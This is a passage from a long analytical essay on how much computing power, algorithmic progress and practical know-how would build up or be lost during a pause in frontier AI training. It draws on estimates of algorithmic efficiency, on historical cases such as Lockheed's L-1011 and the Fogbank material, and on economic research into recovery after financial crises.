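However, older data centres can typically power and cool only about 20 kilowatts per rack, while Nvidia's current racks draw 120–140 kilowatts and need liquid cooling. Owners must rebuild the power and cooling systems before installing them. This helps keep A100s running, because the space they occupy has no better use.

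The fibre networks built before the telecoms crash of 2001 outlived the companies that built them. In the late 1990s, telephone and internet companies laid far more optical fibre between American cities than they could use, because once a company had paid to lay one pair of fibres, fifty or a hundred pairs cost only slightly more (Corbato and Cotter, 2005). Demand then grew more slowly than the companies had hoped. By 2002 there had been more than 60 bankruptcies in the industry, and for most of the decade companies laid comparatively little new fibre, according to Communications of the ACM.

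TechFinitive's *The infrastructure nobody wanted is the infrastructure everyone uses* claims that 97.5% of long-distance fibre was unused ("dark") in 2002. That figure overstates the waste, because a company that laid fifty pairs of fibres and needed only one would have planned for 98% of them to be dark from the first day. The spare fibres were a reserve that cost little to keep.

Most of the reserve went to companies that still had money. Level 3, one of the builders, struggled in the crash but raised $500 million in 2002 from investors including Warren Buffett. It then bought the most desirable American networks from failed competitors, and in 2011 it acquired Global Crossing, which had once been worth billions. Lincoln Daily News reports that Level 3's market value rose from about $1 billion in 2001 to $10.5 billion. Feeley (2026), in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody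 Heard What He Said Next*, concludes that investors confuse what happens to an asset's first owner with how long the asset stays useful.

The comparison holds well for buildings and power connections but less well for chips, which can't sit unsold for ten years. Without replacements, a stock of chips that shrinks by 20% a year would fall to 11% of its original size after a decade, and one that shrinks by 5% a year would fall to 60%. Chips would probably be sold sooner, though, because a new owner who paid very little could run them at a profit. Goedecke expects companies short of cash to keep serving customers from old chips for six years or more.

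### Where the reserve grows and where it shrinks

If training runs are capped, the stock of chips keeps growing. It also grows if all training is halted, as long as demand for inference keeps chip purchases above about 30% of their previous level, which is enough to replace losses. When the interruption ends, a developer would have more chips than before, and newer ones if chips keep improving.

A financial crash stops most of the growth in the number of chips. Existing chips stay in use while they earn more than they cost to run, and surviving companies buy them cheaply from those that fail. The total number would probably stay level or shrink slowly until investment returned, but a few strong companies could end up with a larger share of the chips.

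A limit on chip production is the interruption that most clearly shrinks the reserve of computing power, but it does so slowly. Existing chips largely stop becoming obsolete when no new ones are made, so the losses come mainly from chips physically failing. After a three-year limit, half or more of the original computing power would remain. Most of it would be lost only if the limit lasted many years or also covered spare parts.

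The "hardwired pause" would avoid this problem. Better inference-only chips would keep coming out, so owners would have a financial reason to replace their old chips. Governments would still have to make sure the old chips were destroyed, because they could otherwise end up on the second-hand market, where working V100s are already cheap.

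## Whether algorithms keep improving without large training runs

Better algorithms let a developer do more with old chips. The two-year backlog calculated earlier includes a factor of 9 from algorithms, which assumes that efficiency keeps tripling every year while frontier training is halted. Most newer estimates of the yearly rate are higher than 3, but it is much less certain that the rate would hold during a pause.

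### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

Most estimates of algorithmic efficiency count better training data as well as better algorithms. Developers improve their methods and increase their computation at the same time, so it is hard to tell which made a model stronger.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 standard tests. They then assumed that

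capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the amount of capability that extra computation adds, and b is the quality of a developer's algorithms and data. They found k by comparing models of different sizes from the same generation of Llama, since Meta trained each generation with a single recipe. It averaged 0.168 over three generations. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

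e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

In the same data, compute and software together raised frontier capability by about 0.55 units a year. If developers held their training compute constant and b kept rising by 0.3 a year, capability would keep growing at a little over half its usual rate.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses a similar method to estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 3.5 a year. It calculates how much growth in effective compute would explain the growth in the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete, then subtracts the growth in physical compute.

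The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, uses a simpler method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each score on a widely used index, the paper finds the least training compute any model has needed to reach it, and tracks how this minimum falls over time. The weighted average over all scores is about a 57-fold drop per year, while the median is a 16-fold drop.

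The older figure of 3 times a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Anson Ho led the work on that estimate and on the newer one of 6. In Epoch AI's newsletter, he gives his best guess as 10.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | 1.5–64 | Initial training on text, 2012–2023 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5 | 2–37 | Length of software tasks, 2019–2025 |
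| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1–50 | Frontier models on many benchmarks |
| Anson Ho's guess | 10 | 2–50 | All training |
| MIRI's overall guess | 20 | 2–200 | Reaching a capability that already exists |

The two guesses have 80% ranges and the other estimates have 95% ranges.

### Why the estimates differ

MIRI's figure is high partly because it measures how fast other developers catch up with the leaders. Those developers know the goal is reachable and can use distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. But distillation requires a stronger model to learn from. During a pause no stronger models appear, so the catch-up rate mostly shows how quickly other developers could reach the level where the leaders stopped. The lower estimates are more relevant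 to the overhang at the frontier.

MIRI's method is also noisy, with rates for individual scores ranging from 2 to about 30,000 times a year. In the comments to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that the result depended on two models with notoriously inefficient training, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The post's writer left them out and got 44 times a year instead of 57, with the median still at 16. The critic withdrew the objection but still thought the method overestimated progress, because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks and newer models use more computation to answer. By the end, both thought a fall of about 13 times over the following year was likely for one of the highest scores.

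The frontier estimates depend heavily on the slope k. Ho and colleagues get a factor of 4 a year with the slope from Llama 2 and 20 with the slope from Llama 3.1. They had only four models in each generation. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* also takes its slope partly from Llama 3.1, so the two estimates share some weaknesses. No estimate fully covers training after the initial phase, because developers publish little about how much computation it takes.

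A reasonable working estimate is that algorithms at the frontier improve by a factor of 3 to 10 a year. If the pause doesn't slow that rate, they would improve by a factor of 9 to 100 over two years.

### From an idea to a frontier model

A new training method usually goes through four steps:

1. A researcher has an idea or finds one in a paper.
2. The team tries it on small models.
3. If it helps, they repeat the test at larger sizes to see whether the gain holds.
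4. The developer adopts it in a frontier training run, along with many other changes.

A cap on the size of training runs rules out the last step and the largest tests in step 3. If OpenAI is typical, the cap leaves most research compute unaffected. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes that OpenAI uses about a tenth of its research and training compute to train its finished models and the rest for experiments. A halt to all training rules out everything after step 1 except work on running existing models.

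Losing the large tests could do more damage than their small number suggests. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many new methods "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Small tests can also miss methods that help only stronger models. Anson Ho thinks training on human feedback and training models to reason would probably have been a waste of time with a model as weak as GPT-2, though both became very important later. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reports that the largest past advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

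### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the algorithmic gains of 2012–2023. They took a small transformer (the network design behind today's language models), swapped out one modern component at a time and measured how much more computation the model then needed. Most components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of 2. Together, all the changes they tested reduced it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an older design called the LSTM. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements overlapped a good deal.

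They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, and the transformer's advantage grew with scale. It was 7.9 times at a modest level of performance and 29 times at a more demanding one. They extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023 and got a total gain of about 3,360 times:

- The switch from the LSTM to an early transformer accounts for 352 times.
- A better balance between model size and the amount of training data accounts for 3.7 times.
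- Everything else they counted accounts for 2.6 times.

On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the better balance make up 88% of the total. If this is right, much of the apparently steady progress came from developers spending more computation on two old ideas, and holding the size of training runs fixed would stop that part of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues say that limits on compute, including legal ones, could slow algorithmic progress substantially. They add that such limits would make new ideas of this kind harder to recognise, because their benefits may look modest in small tests.

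But scale-dependence slows progress during the pause more than it prevents catch-up afterward. A developer doesn't have to rediscover the transformer, and if it restarts with a much larger training run, it gets the transformer's larger advantage at that scale as well as the extra computation. A developer that restarts at its old size doesn't get that larger advantage. During the pause, all developers lose the chance to find the next idea whose advantage grows with scale.

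The 88% figure is also fairly uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 2023 training runs from experiments that used roughly 100,000 times less compute, so a small error in the slope changes the result a lot. They ran no experiments on training data and left out reasoning models. Anson Ho points to a recent year in which capabilities improved without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does.

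Patel and Han (2026) tested the role of data directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained small models using different combinations of public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes by 3.7. The combined gain was 1.57 times a year, about half the usual estimate, possibly because the models were too small to show gains that depend on scale.

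Their result suggests that much of the progress would continue under a cap on training runs, since researchers can compare datasets with small models. But Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models. They also think work on model design was valuable mainly because it made larger training runs possible, for example by keeping them stable. Engineers have little reason to solve problems such as instability, and no way to test the solutions, until someone attempts a larger run.

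### Whether researchers can make up for missing experiments

If a pause leaves developers with fewer experiments, they could put more effort into choosing them. How far this works depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research compute K and research labour L. In the standard formula, research effort is

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where γ is the weight on compute. When σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for almost any shortage of compute. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input sets a ceiling on research effort, and at σ = 0 extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

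Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to salaries, these companies bought far more of it per employee. This gives σ = 2.58, which suggests that labour and compute are good substitutes.

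But frontier models were also growing, so an experiment close to frontier size took more compute. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, and got σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In that version, labour and experiments hardly substitute for each other.

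Neither result is strong evidence, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* makes an assumption that implies OpenAI's research compute was nine times its training compute. A wrong but constant ratio wouldn't affect the estimates, but Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

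The second version measures the number of near-frontier experiments as research compute divided by training compute. A cap on training runs holds training compute down while research compute can keep growing, so developers could run more experiments at the permitted size every year. Progress at that size might even speed up, but nobody could check whether the new methods also worked in larger models until the cap was lifted. If all training halted, the number of experiments would fall to zero, and with σ near zero, no number of researchers could compensate.

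Other estimates fall between the two extremes. The AI Futures Model estimates, from interviews and surveys, that ten times as much experiment compute gives about 2.5 times as much research effort. At that rate, halving experiment compute would reduce research effort by about a quarter. Another estimate, for OpenAI, puts compute's weight at about a third, so ten times as much compute would give about 2.1 times as much effort.

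In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that better algorithms let each experiment use less compute, which is a further reason to expect substitution. Whitfill and Wu reply that the same algorithms raise the effective size of frontier models by just as much, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. The question remains open. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a more recent economic model that omits experiment compute, though the paper notes that such compute could be a strong complement to labour and hold back progress.

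The table shows how much the algorithmic part of a two-year backlog depends on the rate of progress before the pause and the pause's effect on that rate. "Half speed" means a developer makes one year's usual progress in two years.

| Gain per year before the pause | Full speed | Half speed | Quarter speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 36 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 3.2 |

Nobody has measured which column applies. If a cap leaves most experiments legal, algorithms will probably improve at between half and full speed, at least for the first two years. If all training stops, a quarter speed or less is more plausible. A rate of 6 at half speed, together with better hardware, gives a total backlog of 11 to 13, a little below the 16 calculated earlier, because the higher rate roughly offsets the slowdown.

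### What builds up unused

Some of the backlog would consist of published methods that nobody had tried at frontier scale. University researchers mostly train small models, so a cap on large runs would hardly affect them. A developer could draw on several years of these researchers' papers for the next frontier run, but it couldn't just multiply the claimed gains together. Ten methods that each cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.3 would together cut it by a factor of 14 if they were independent. With as much overlap as Gundlach and colleagues found, they would cut it by a factor of about 6. Some methods would also fail at scale, and developers would need time after the pause to find out which.

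Training data is easier to stockpile. OpenAI and Anthropic already spend billions of dollars on data, including automatically scored practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Companies could keep commissioning these tasks, collecting expert answers and filtering web text. Existing models could also write new training examples, which requires only inference. But Patel and Han point out that cleaner versions of the same web pages can't bring gains indefinitely. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow rapid software progress but not stop it.

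Developers can also get more from a finished model by giving it tools, having several copies check one another's work or letting it reason for longer before it answers. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics tests by as much as they would have with roughly ten times the training compute. Those models needed additional training, which a strict halt would forbid, but developers could keep improving tools and prompts under any pause that allowed inference. These improvements would make existing models more useful straight away, and many of the techniques would work on the next, stronger model as soon as it was ready.

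### Research by AI systems

Existing models can still run and do research during a pause on training. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms, found changes that cut the training time of language models by 1%. Eth and Davidson argue that once AI systems can do all the work of AI research, developers could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today. They add that software might then improve faster and faster without new chips.

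A pause could increase the supply of this labour. The number of copies a company can run depends on how many inference chips it has and how efficiently it uses them. The company could switch its training chips to inference as soon as frontier training stops. If its inference compute then grew by a factor of 2.6 a year, as total AI compute recently did, it could run about 6.8 times as many copies after two years, even without more efficient software.

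Estimates of what the extra labour would achieve vary widely. The estimate for OpenAI that gives compute a weight of one-third gives labour the other two-thirds, so a hundred times more labour would produce about 22 times more research effort. The AI Futures forecasters put the benefit of a hundred times more coding labour at only two or three times. Part of the gap exists because they count only coding and leave out the judgement needed to choose experiments. If experiments and labour can't substitute for each other at all, the extra copies would add nothing.

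The work these systems could do depends on the type of pause. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han quote, notes that many past improvements in data are the kind that automated researchers could find by training models on different datasets and comparing the results. A cap would allow this with small models. Under a halt to all training, AI systems could still write and filter data, build practice tasks and plan experiments for later, but they couldn't test a new training method.

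Either kind of pause would also weaken the feedback loop that Eth and Davidson describe, because the automated researchers couldn't train much stronger successors. They would stay close to their level at the start of the pause, apart from gains in how developers run them. A pause that starts before AI systems can do much research therefore reduces the flow of ideas more than one that starts afterwards.

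## The loss of researchers and practical know-how

A developer that resumes training after a pause needs chips, methods and people who know how to use them. Some of what these people know is tacit knowledge, which they learned by practice and never fully wrote down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition by Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who studied nuclear weapons at the University of Edinburgh. They define explicit knowledge as knowledge that people can put into words or symbols and pass on in documents or computer files. Nobody has recorded tacit knowledge this way, and perhaps nobody can. Most cyclists, for example, couldn't explain how they stay upright.

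Frontier training seems to need tacit knowledge for several tasks:

- Running very large clusters. Engineers need to know which faults they can work around and which will come back.
- Diagnosing a run that goes wrong. When a model stops improving, the cause may be bad data, a software bug, a faulty chip or a poorly chosen setting, and the symptoms can look alike.
- Judging which new methods will still help in a much larger model.
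- Choosing and mixing training data.

No known study measures how quickly a frontier AI team loses these skills when it stops training models. The closest evidence comes from other fields, none of which is very similar to AI.

### Lost scientists and bombed buildings

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares two losses to German science, the Nazi government's dismissal of many scientists and the later destruction of university facilities by bombing in the Second World War. Neither loss depended on how much research a university was about to produce, so Waldinger could treat later changes in output as effects of the losses.

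When a science department lost 10% of its scientists, weighted by quality, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run. Losing 10% of its physical capital to bombing cut output by 0.05 standard deviations. The effect of losing scientists persisted in the long run, while the effect of the bombing didn't. Losing star scientists was especially damaging.

This suggests that a pause that scatters researchers would do more lasting damage than one that leaves data centres idle. But AI companies could rehire their researchers after a pause, whereas the dismissed scientists had little chance of returning under the Nazis. AI research also depends far more on expensive equipment than most science did in the 1930s, so people probably matter less relative to equipment than they did then. And many of the dismissed scientists continued their work abroad, so a university's loss wasn't always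 a loss to science.

### Forgetting in an aircraft factory

Waldinger measured the effects of people leaving. A company could also lose skill during a pause because its staff stop practising, and Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), studied a case that involved both kinds of loss. Lockheed built 250 L-1011 airliners between 1970 and 1984 and recorded the hours of labour that went into each one. Yearly output varied between 4 and 42 planes.

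At first the labour hours per plane fell as Wright's law predicts, and the 112th plane took about a sixth as many hours as the first. Then a slump in air travel cut production, and the hours per plane rose. They were still rising when production recovered, and reached a second peak at plane 181 in March 1980.

Benkard explained this by letting the company's experience decay:

E(t) = δ × E(t−1) + q(t−1)

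E is the stock of experience in a given month, q is the number of planes built in a month, and δ is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. Wright's law is the case in which δ equals 1. Benkard estimated δ at 0.96, so about 61% of experience (0.96¹²) survived a year. Forgetting accounted for more than three-quarters of the variation that ordinary learning had left unexplained. A strike in 1977 and the cost of changing the production rate explained much less.

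The next table applies the formula to a complete stop in production, using Benkard's finding that each doubling of experience cut labour by 35–40%. Lockheed never stopped completely during these years, so the figures for longer periods are extrapolations.

| Time without production | Experience left | Labour for the next plane, relative to before the stop |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 78% | 1.2 times |
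| 1 year | 61% | 1.4 times |
| 2 years | 38% | 1.8–2.1 times |
| 5 years | 9% | 5–6 times |
| 10 years | Under 1% | Roughly a fresh start |

Under the same formula, if a factory had settled at a steady rate of production before the stop and returns to that rate afterwards, it regains half of its lost experience in about 17 months, however long the stop was.

These rates are probably too high for AI. Lockheed laid off workers when orders fell and often couldn't get the same people back. Its union contract made this worse by letting senior workers claim better jobs as they opened, so filling one vacancy could move as many as ten people into unfamiliar work. Benkard's data can't be used to separate the effects of this turnover from forgetting by individuals. An AI company that kept its team together would avoid much of the loss.

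Aircraft workers also learn mainly by repeating manual tasks, whereas in chemical and semiconductor plants, as Benkard notes, learning comes mostly from engineers who fine-tune the process. Model training is closer to the latter, and much of the fine-tuning stays in the software after the engineer leaves. However, Lockheed lost know-how quickly partly because workers repeated some tasks only rarely, and frontier training runs are also rare and can last for months.

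The wartime evidence on forgetting is mixed. Ford's hours per armoured car kept falling after output dropped. But Benkard cites a study of wartime shipbuilding by Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), which found even faster forgetting than at Lockheed. For military aircraft, he argues that production was usually too steady for forgetting to show up clearly. The same figures might fit either a learning rate of 20% with no forgetting or a rate of 25% with some forgetting.

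### Copying the atomic bomb

Nuclear weapons are a test of how far written instructions can replace experience. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that if design work stopped and no new designers learned the craft, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", and building them again would partly resemble inventing them.

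The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* compares the Soviet and British bomb projects with the American one. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet scientists set out to copy it, with Stalin's full support, and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

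The comparison overstates the role of skill, because both countries also had to produce plutonium, and the Soviet Union had to do so after a devastating war. The four years therefore include more than the time it took to relearn bomb design. Interviews give more direct evidence. Designers at the two main American weapons laboratories told MacKenzie and Spinardi that they still needed human judgement even with their computer programs, some of which had a million lines of code. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers.

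MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take short cuts could still put together a crude nuclear device reasonably quickly after such a loss. An AI developer might similarly restart with a training run that uses extra chips to make up for poor technique.

### Remaking Fogbank

Fogbank is a classified material used in some American nuclear warheads. The United States made it in the 1980s and closed the production facility in the 1990s. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, decided it needed more.

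According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the NNSA had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Only a small pilot plant remained. The agency planned to open a new facility in March 2005 and spend two years relearning the process there, but the facility opened about a year late. In March 2007 the final batches had problems, and an emergency effort failed to fix them in time. The agency finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year behind schedule, and the problems cost $69 million.

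According to a Los Alamos National Laboratory article described in TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, staff rebuilt the process for making Fogbank from historical records, but the new material was too pure. The original had contained an essential impurity, and the NNSA had to change the process to put it back. The records alone had not shown which details mattered.

In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA denies losing the recipe for Fogbank and describes the difficulties as normal for a new production line, though it accepts that the departure of experienced staff made them worse. The GAO also puts much of the blame on management. The facility opened late, and the warhead was delayed by almost exactly the same amount of time. The NNSA had also stopped funding work at the pilot plant for a time,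 and had dropped research on a substitute material because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. An earlier internal review had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

Fogbank is therefore evidence that lost know-how can add months to a restart, but the full year overstates its effect. Better records might have shortened the delay. Workers at Rocky Flats, a plant that made the plutonium cores of warheads, documented every process in detail. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) reports that its staff still use those records decades later.

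### Where AI researchers would go

People are more likely to keep their skills if they stay close to their old work, and a cap on the size of training runs would disrupt that work least. Researchers could still train models below the cap and compare datasets, and engineers could still run large clusters for experiments. They would lose practice only with the very largest runs, but that practice might matter because skills from smaller runs may not fully transfer. Only about 70% of the production tasks overlapped between two versions of the Lockheed L-1011 airliner, even though both were built in the same plants.

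If all training stopped, many engineers would probably move to inference and products, often at the same company. They would still deal with failing chips and overloaded networks. But a broken chip disrupts inference much less than a large training run, so they would get little practice at keeping thousands of chips synchronized. Data specialists couldn't train models to test whether their choices helped.

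Some people would move to safety research. Those who study how existing models behave or work internally would stay familiar with the models and be easy to bring back to AI development. A pause meant for safety research might therefore preserve a good deal of skill, especially if it allowed small training runs.

A pause in only one country could lead researchers to move abroad. Waldinger's results suggest that research in the country they leave could remain weaker long after the pause ended. The effect on the frontier worldwide would be much smaller, because the researchers would keep using their skills abroad. An international pause would prevent them from doing so, but more people might then leave AI altogether.

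A ban on research or a financial crash would probably cause the greatest loss of researchers and know-how, because companies would have less work for their researchers or less money to pay them. Some would find careers in other fields and not want to return. But if a large overhang had built up by the time a ban ended, companies would have good reason to offer high salaries to get them back. After a crash, companies would have to wait for investors to fund them again before they could do this.

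A company that expects to restart soon also has a reason to pay people to stay. While the NNSA struggled with Fogbank, the plant that assembles the warheads spent $24 million in one year on standby, partly to maintain its technicians' skills. Large AI companies could use inference revenue to do the same during a training pause, but they would have less reason to if they didn't know when the pause would end.

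### What survives without the original team

AI developers have much better records than the makers of Fogbank had. Training code runs as written, and a copy of the old code and data would include any accidental feature that turned out to matter. Companies can also keep logs of past runs, and some publish what happened, as Meta did with the hardware failures during Llama 3's training. But a developer restarting after several years would want to use new chips, new methods and a larger cluster, and the old records would not cover that combination.

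Model weights, the numbers adjusted during training, also survive. A developer that has saved a finished model can copy it at almost no cost and often continue training from it, whereas Lockheed had to build each plane again. Losing skills could slow a developer's progress beyond its old frontier but wouldn't make its existing models worse.

While the leader loses skill during a pause, other developers might gain it by reading the leader's papers, hiring its former staff and practising with any training that the rules allowed. When the pause ended, more companies might be able to train at the old frontier than before. The field would then depend less on any one team, and the delay to the next capability would depend on how soon the first company restarted successfully. But the followers could learn only what the leader already knew, and nobody would have practised at the next scale. Britain's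 experience with the atomic bomb also suggests that even people who worked on the original project may need years to repeat it in a new place.

AI assistants might preserve more practical know-how than documents do. They already do some AI research, and a model that has helped engineers write training code or find faults keeps that ability for as long as its weights exist, whereas engineers retire or move to other fields. A company can also run many copies of the model. If engineers record their decisions and the results while they work with an assistant, some knowledge that used to be tacit becomes data for later models.

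This is probably the strongest reason to expect less skill loss in AI than in the older cases. But an assistant can't learn from decisions that nobody recorded, and it would have no more experience than the engineers of working at the next scale. A pause that restricted the use of AI systems in AI research would also leave developers without the assistants until it ended. By then, a team that had relied on them heavily might have fewer people able to check their advice.

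### From six months to ten years

After six months, most teams would still exist, and many people would have spent the time on related work. Even if they lost experience at Lockheed's rate, 78% of it would remain. The extra delay would probably be a few weeks, unless the first large run failed. Restarting a three-month run near its end would add about three months.

After a two-year pause, a company would probably need to bring back people from other jobs and teach new staff. Its developers would also have to learn to use a new generation of chips, which they would have had to do without a pause too, but with recent practice. A sensible company might begin with a medium-sized run to find problems cheaply, which could take several months. This estimate is a guess based on the length of a training run, since no study gives a better figure.

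Relearning lost skills mostly postpones catch-up without using up the overhang, because chips and algorithms can keep improving while the team practises. If a team takes six months to become competent again, capabilities due in those six months will arrive late. After that, the team can use all the accumulated improvements, and its lost skill may not delay later capabilities at all. The loss lasts longer if important ideas come only from building each model in turn.

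After ten years, the type of pause matters more than the exact rate of forgetting. Under a cap, universities and companies could keep teaching a new generation to train smaller models, while a strict research ban might leave nobody to take over. American weapons designers faced a similar problem when nuclear testing ended. Gusterson (2005) describes how those who stayed used simulations to train new scientists to maintain weapons they couldn't test, and tried to interpret test data from the 1950s and 1960s. They kept the field going, but they had a large archive and a core of experts who were still fully employed.

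If a ban on AI research dispersed the experts for ten years, lost skill alone could plausibly add a year or more to a restart, even with good records. This would make the pause harder to reverse, which some people would see as an advantage. But Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of making disarmament hard to reverse, alongside changes to materials, institutions and governance. If governments left the data centres and chip factories in place, investors would have a strong incentive to pay people to relearn the lost skills.

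## Whether investment and output return to trend after a crash

After a financial crash, investors may have less money to spend on rehiring researchers and replacing old chips, and less confidence that they will earn it back. Economists have long disagreed about whether output and investment return to their earlier path after such a shock or stay below it permanently.

### A string glued to a board

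Milton Friedman put forward the more hopeful view in 1964. He compared output to an elastic string that is lightly glued to the underside of a board and is occasionally plucked downwards. The string always springs back. On this view, a recession is a temporary fall below what the economy can produce, and a deeper fall leads to a larger recovery. The size of a boom shouldn't predict the size of the next recession, because each pluck is a separate event.

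Dupraz, Nakamura and Steinsson (2019), in *A Plucking Model of Business Cycles*, tested this on the American unemployment rate from 1948 to February 2020. For every extra percentage point that unemployment rose in a downturn, it fell by an extra 1.12 points in the recovery that followed. The size of a recovery had no statistically significant relation to the size of the next downturn. Both results fit Friedman's plucking model, though unemployment fell more slowly in recoveries (0.9 points a year) than it rose in downturns (1.9 points a year).

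Unemployment can return to its old level while output stays below its earlier trend. Some people may have stopped looking for work, and those with jobs may have less equipment or older technology than they would have had without the crash. After the 2008 crisis, American unemployment eventually fell back to a low level, but the share of the population in work was still clearly below its earlier trend.

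### Shocks that move the path

The less hopeful view is that a shock can shift the path itself. Let x be the gap between output and its trend, and let

x(t) = ρ × x(t−1) + e(t)

Here ρ is the share of last year's gap that remains this year, and e is any new shock. If ρ is 0.8, about 11% of a gap remains after ten years. If ρ is 1, all of it remains, and we can no longer use the old trend to predict where output is heading.

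Nelson and Plosser (1982) tested 14 long-run American economic series and couldn't rule out a ρ of 1, meaning a permanent loss, for 13 of them. The exception was unemployment, where Dupraz and colleagues later found full recoveries, so the two results are compatible. But failing to rule out a value is weak evidence for it. With a ρ of 0.98, 82% of a gap would remain after ten years, which is hard to distinguish from a permanent loss using a century of data from one country.

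Cerra, Fatás and Saxena (2023), in *Hysteresis and Business Cycles*, review how economists tried to overcome this problem. One method compares how much growth varies over long periods with how much it varies over single years. The ratio should be about 1 if shocks are permanent and close to 0 if they fade. Cochrane (1988) got about a third for the United States, which suggests that most of a typical shock eventually fades. Cogley (1990) got an average of 1.16 for nine industrial countries. The American figure may be unusual because the Great Depression and the wartime boom dominate the US data.

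Studies of many countries have larger samples and clearer crises. In *Growth Dynamics*, Cerra and Saxena (2008) found that output stayed low after financial crises, with no significant rebound. Across 190 countries, the lasting loss averaged 5% after a balance of payments crisis (when a country can't pay for its imports or foreign debts), 10% after a banking crisis and 15% after both together. In *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions*, Cerra and Saxena (2018) studied all recessions between 1974 and 2012 and again found permanent losses.

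*Growth Dynamics* (Mueller 2012), a comment on the 2008 article, showed that the article's coding of civil wars misrepresented their effect. With the coding corrected, the average civil war reduced output by 18%, more than any of the other crises. The article had reported a partial rebound after civil wars, which might have suggested that countries replace destroyed buildings more easily than they repair their banks.

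Reinhart and Rogoff (2014), in *Recovery from Financial Crises*, measured how long countries took to regain their pre-crisis income per person, which is easier than returning to trend. The average across 100 banking crises was about eight years. If income per person would otherwise have grown 2% a year, a country that regains its old level after eight years is still about 15% below its old trend.

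Showing that the crises caused these losses is harder. Technological progress might have slowed anyway, and the slowdown could have helped bring on the crisis. John Fernald and colleagues point out that American productivity growth had already weakened before 2008. Studies of interest rates can avoid this problem. A country that fixes its exchange rate and lets money move freely across its borders has to follow foreign interest rates, whatever the state of its own economy. Jordà, Singh and Taylor (2020) used such cases in 17 countries over 125 years and found that a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates left output about 6% lower after 12 years, or about 2.5% lower in the data since the Second World War. A rise in foreign interest rates doesn't destroy any technology at home, so this is good evidence that a temporary shock can cause a very long loss, an effect economists call hysteresis.

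Whether ρ is 1 or slightly less matters little for a ten-year forecast of AI, because a loss that lasts for decades is effectively permanent over that period.

### Why capital tends to return

The standard explanation for recovery is that capital earns more when it is scarce. In the growth model that Robert Solow published in 1956, people invest a fixed share *s* of output. Let *k* be capital per unit of "effective" labour, which is the number of workers multiplied by their level of technology. Output per unit of effective labour is k^α, where α is capital's share of income. Capital then changes according to

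dk/dt = s × k^α − (n + g + δ) × k

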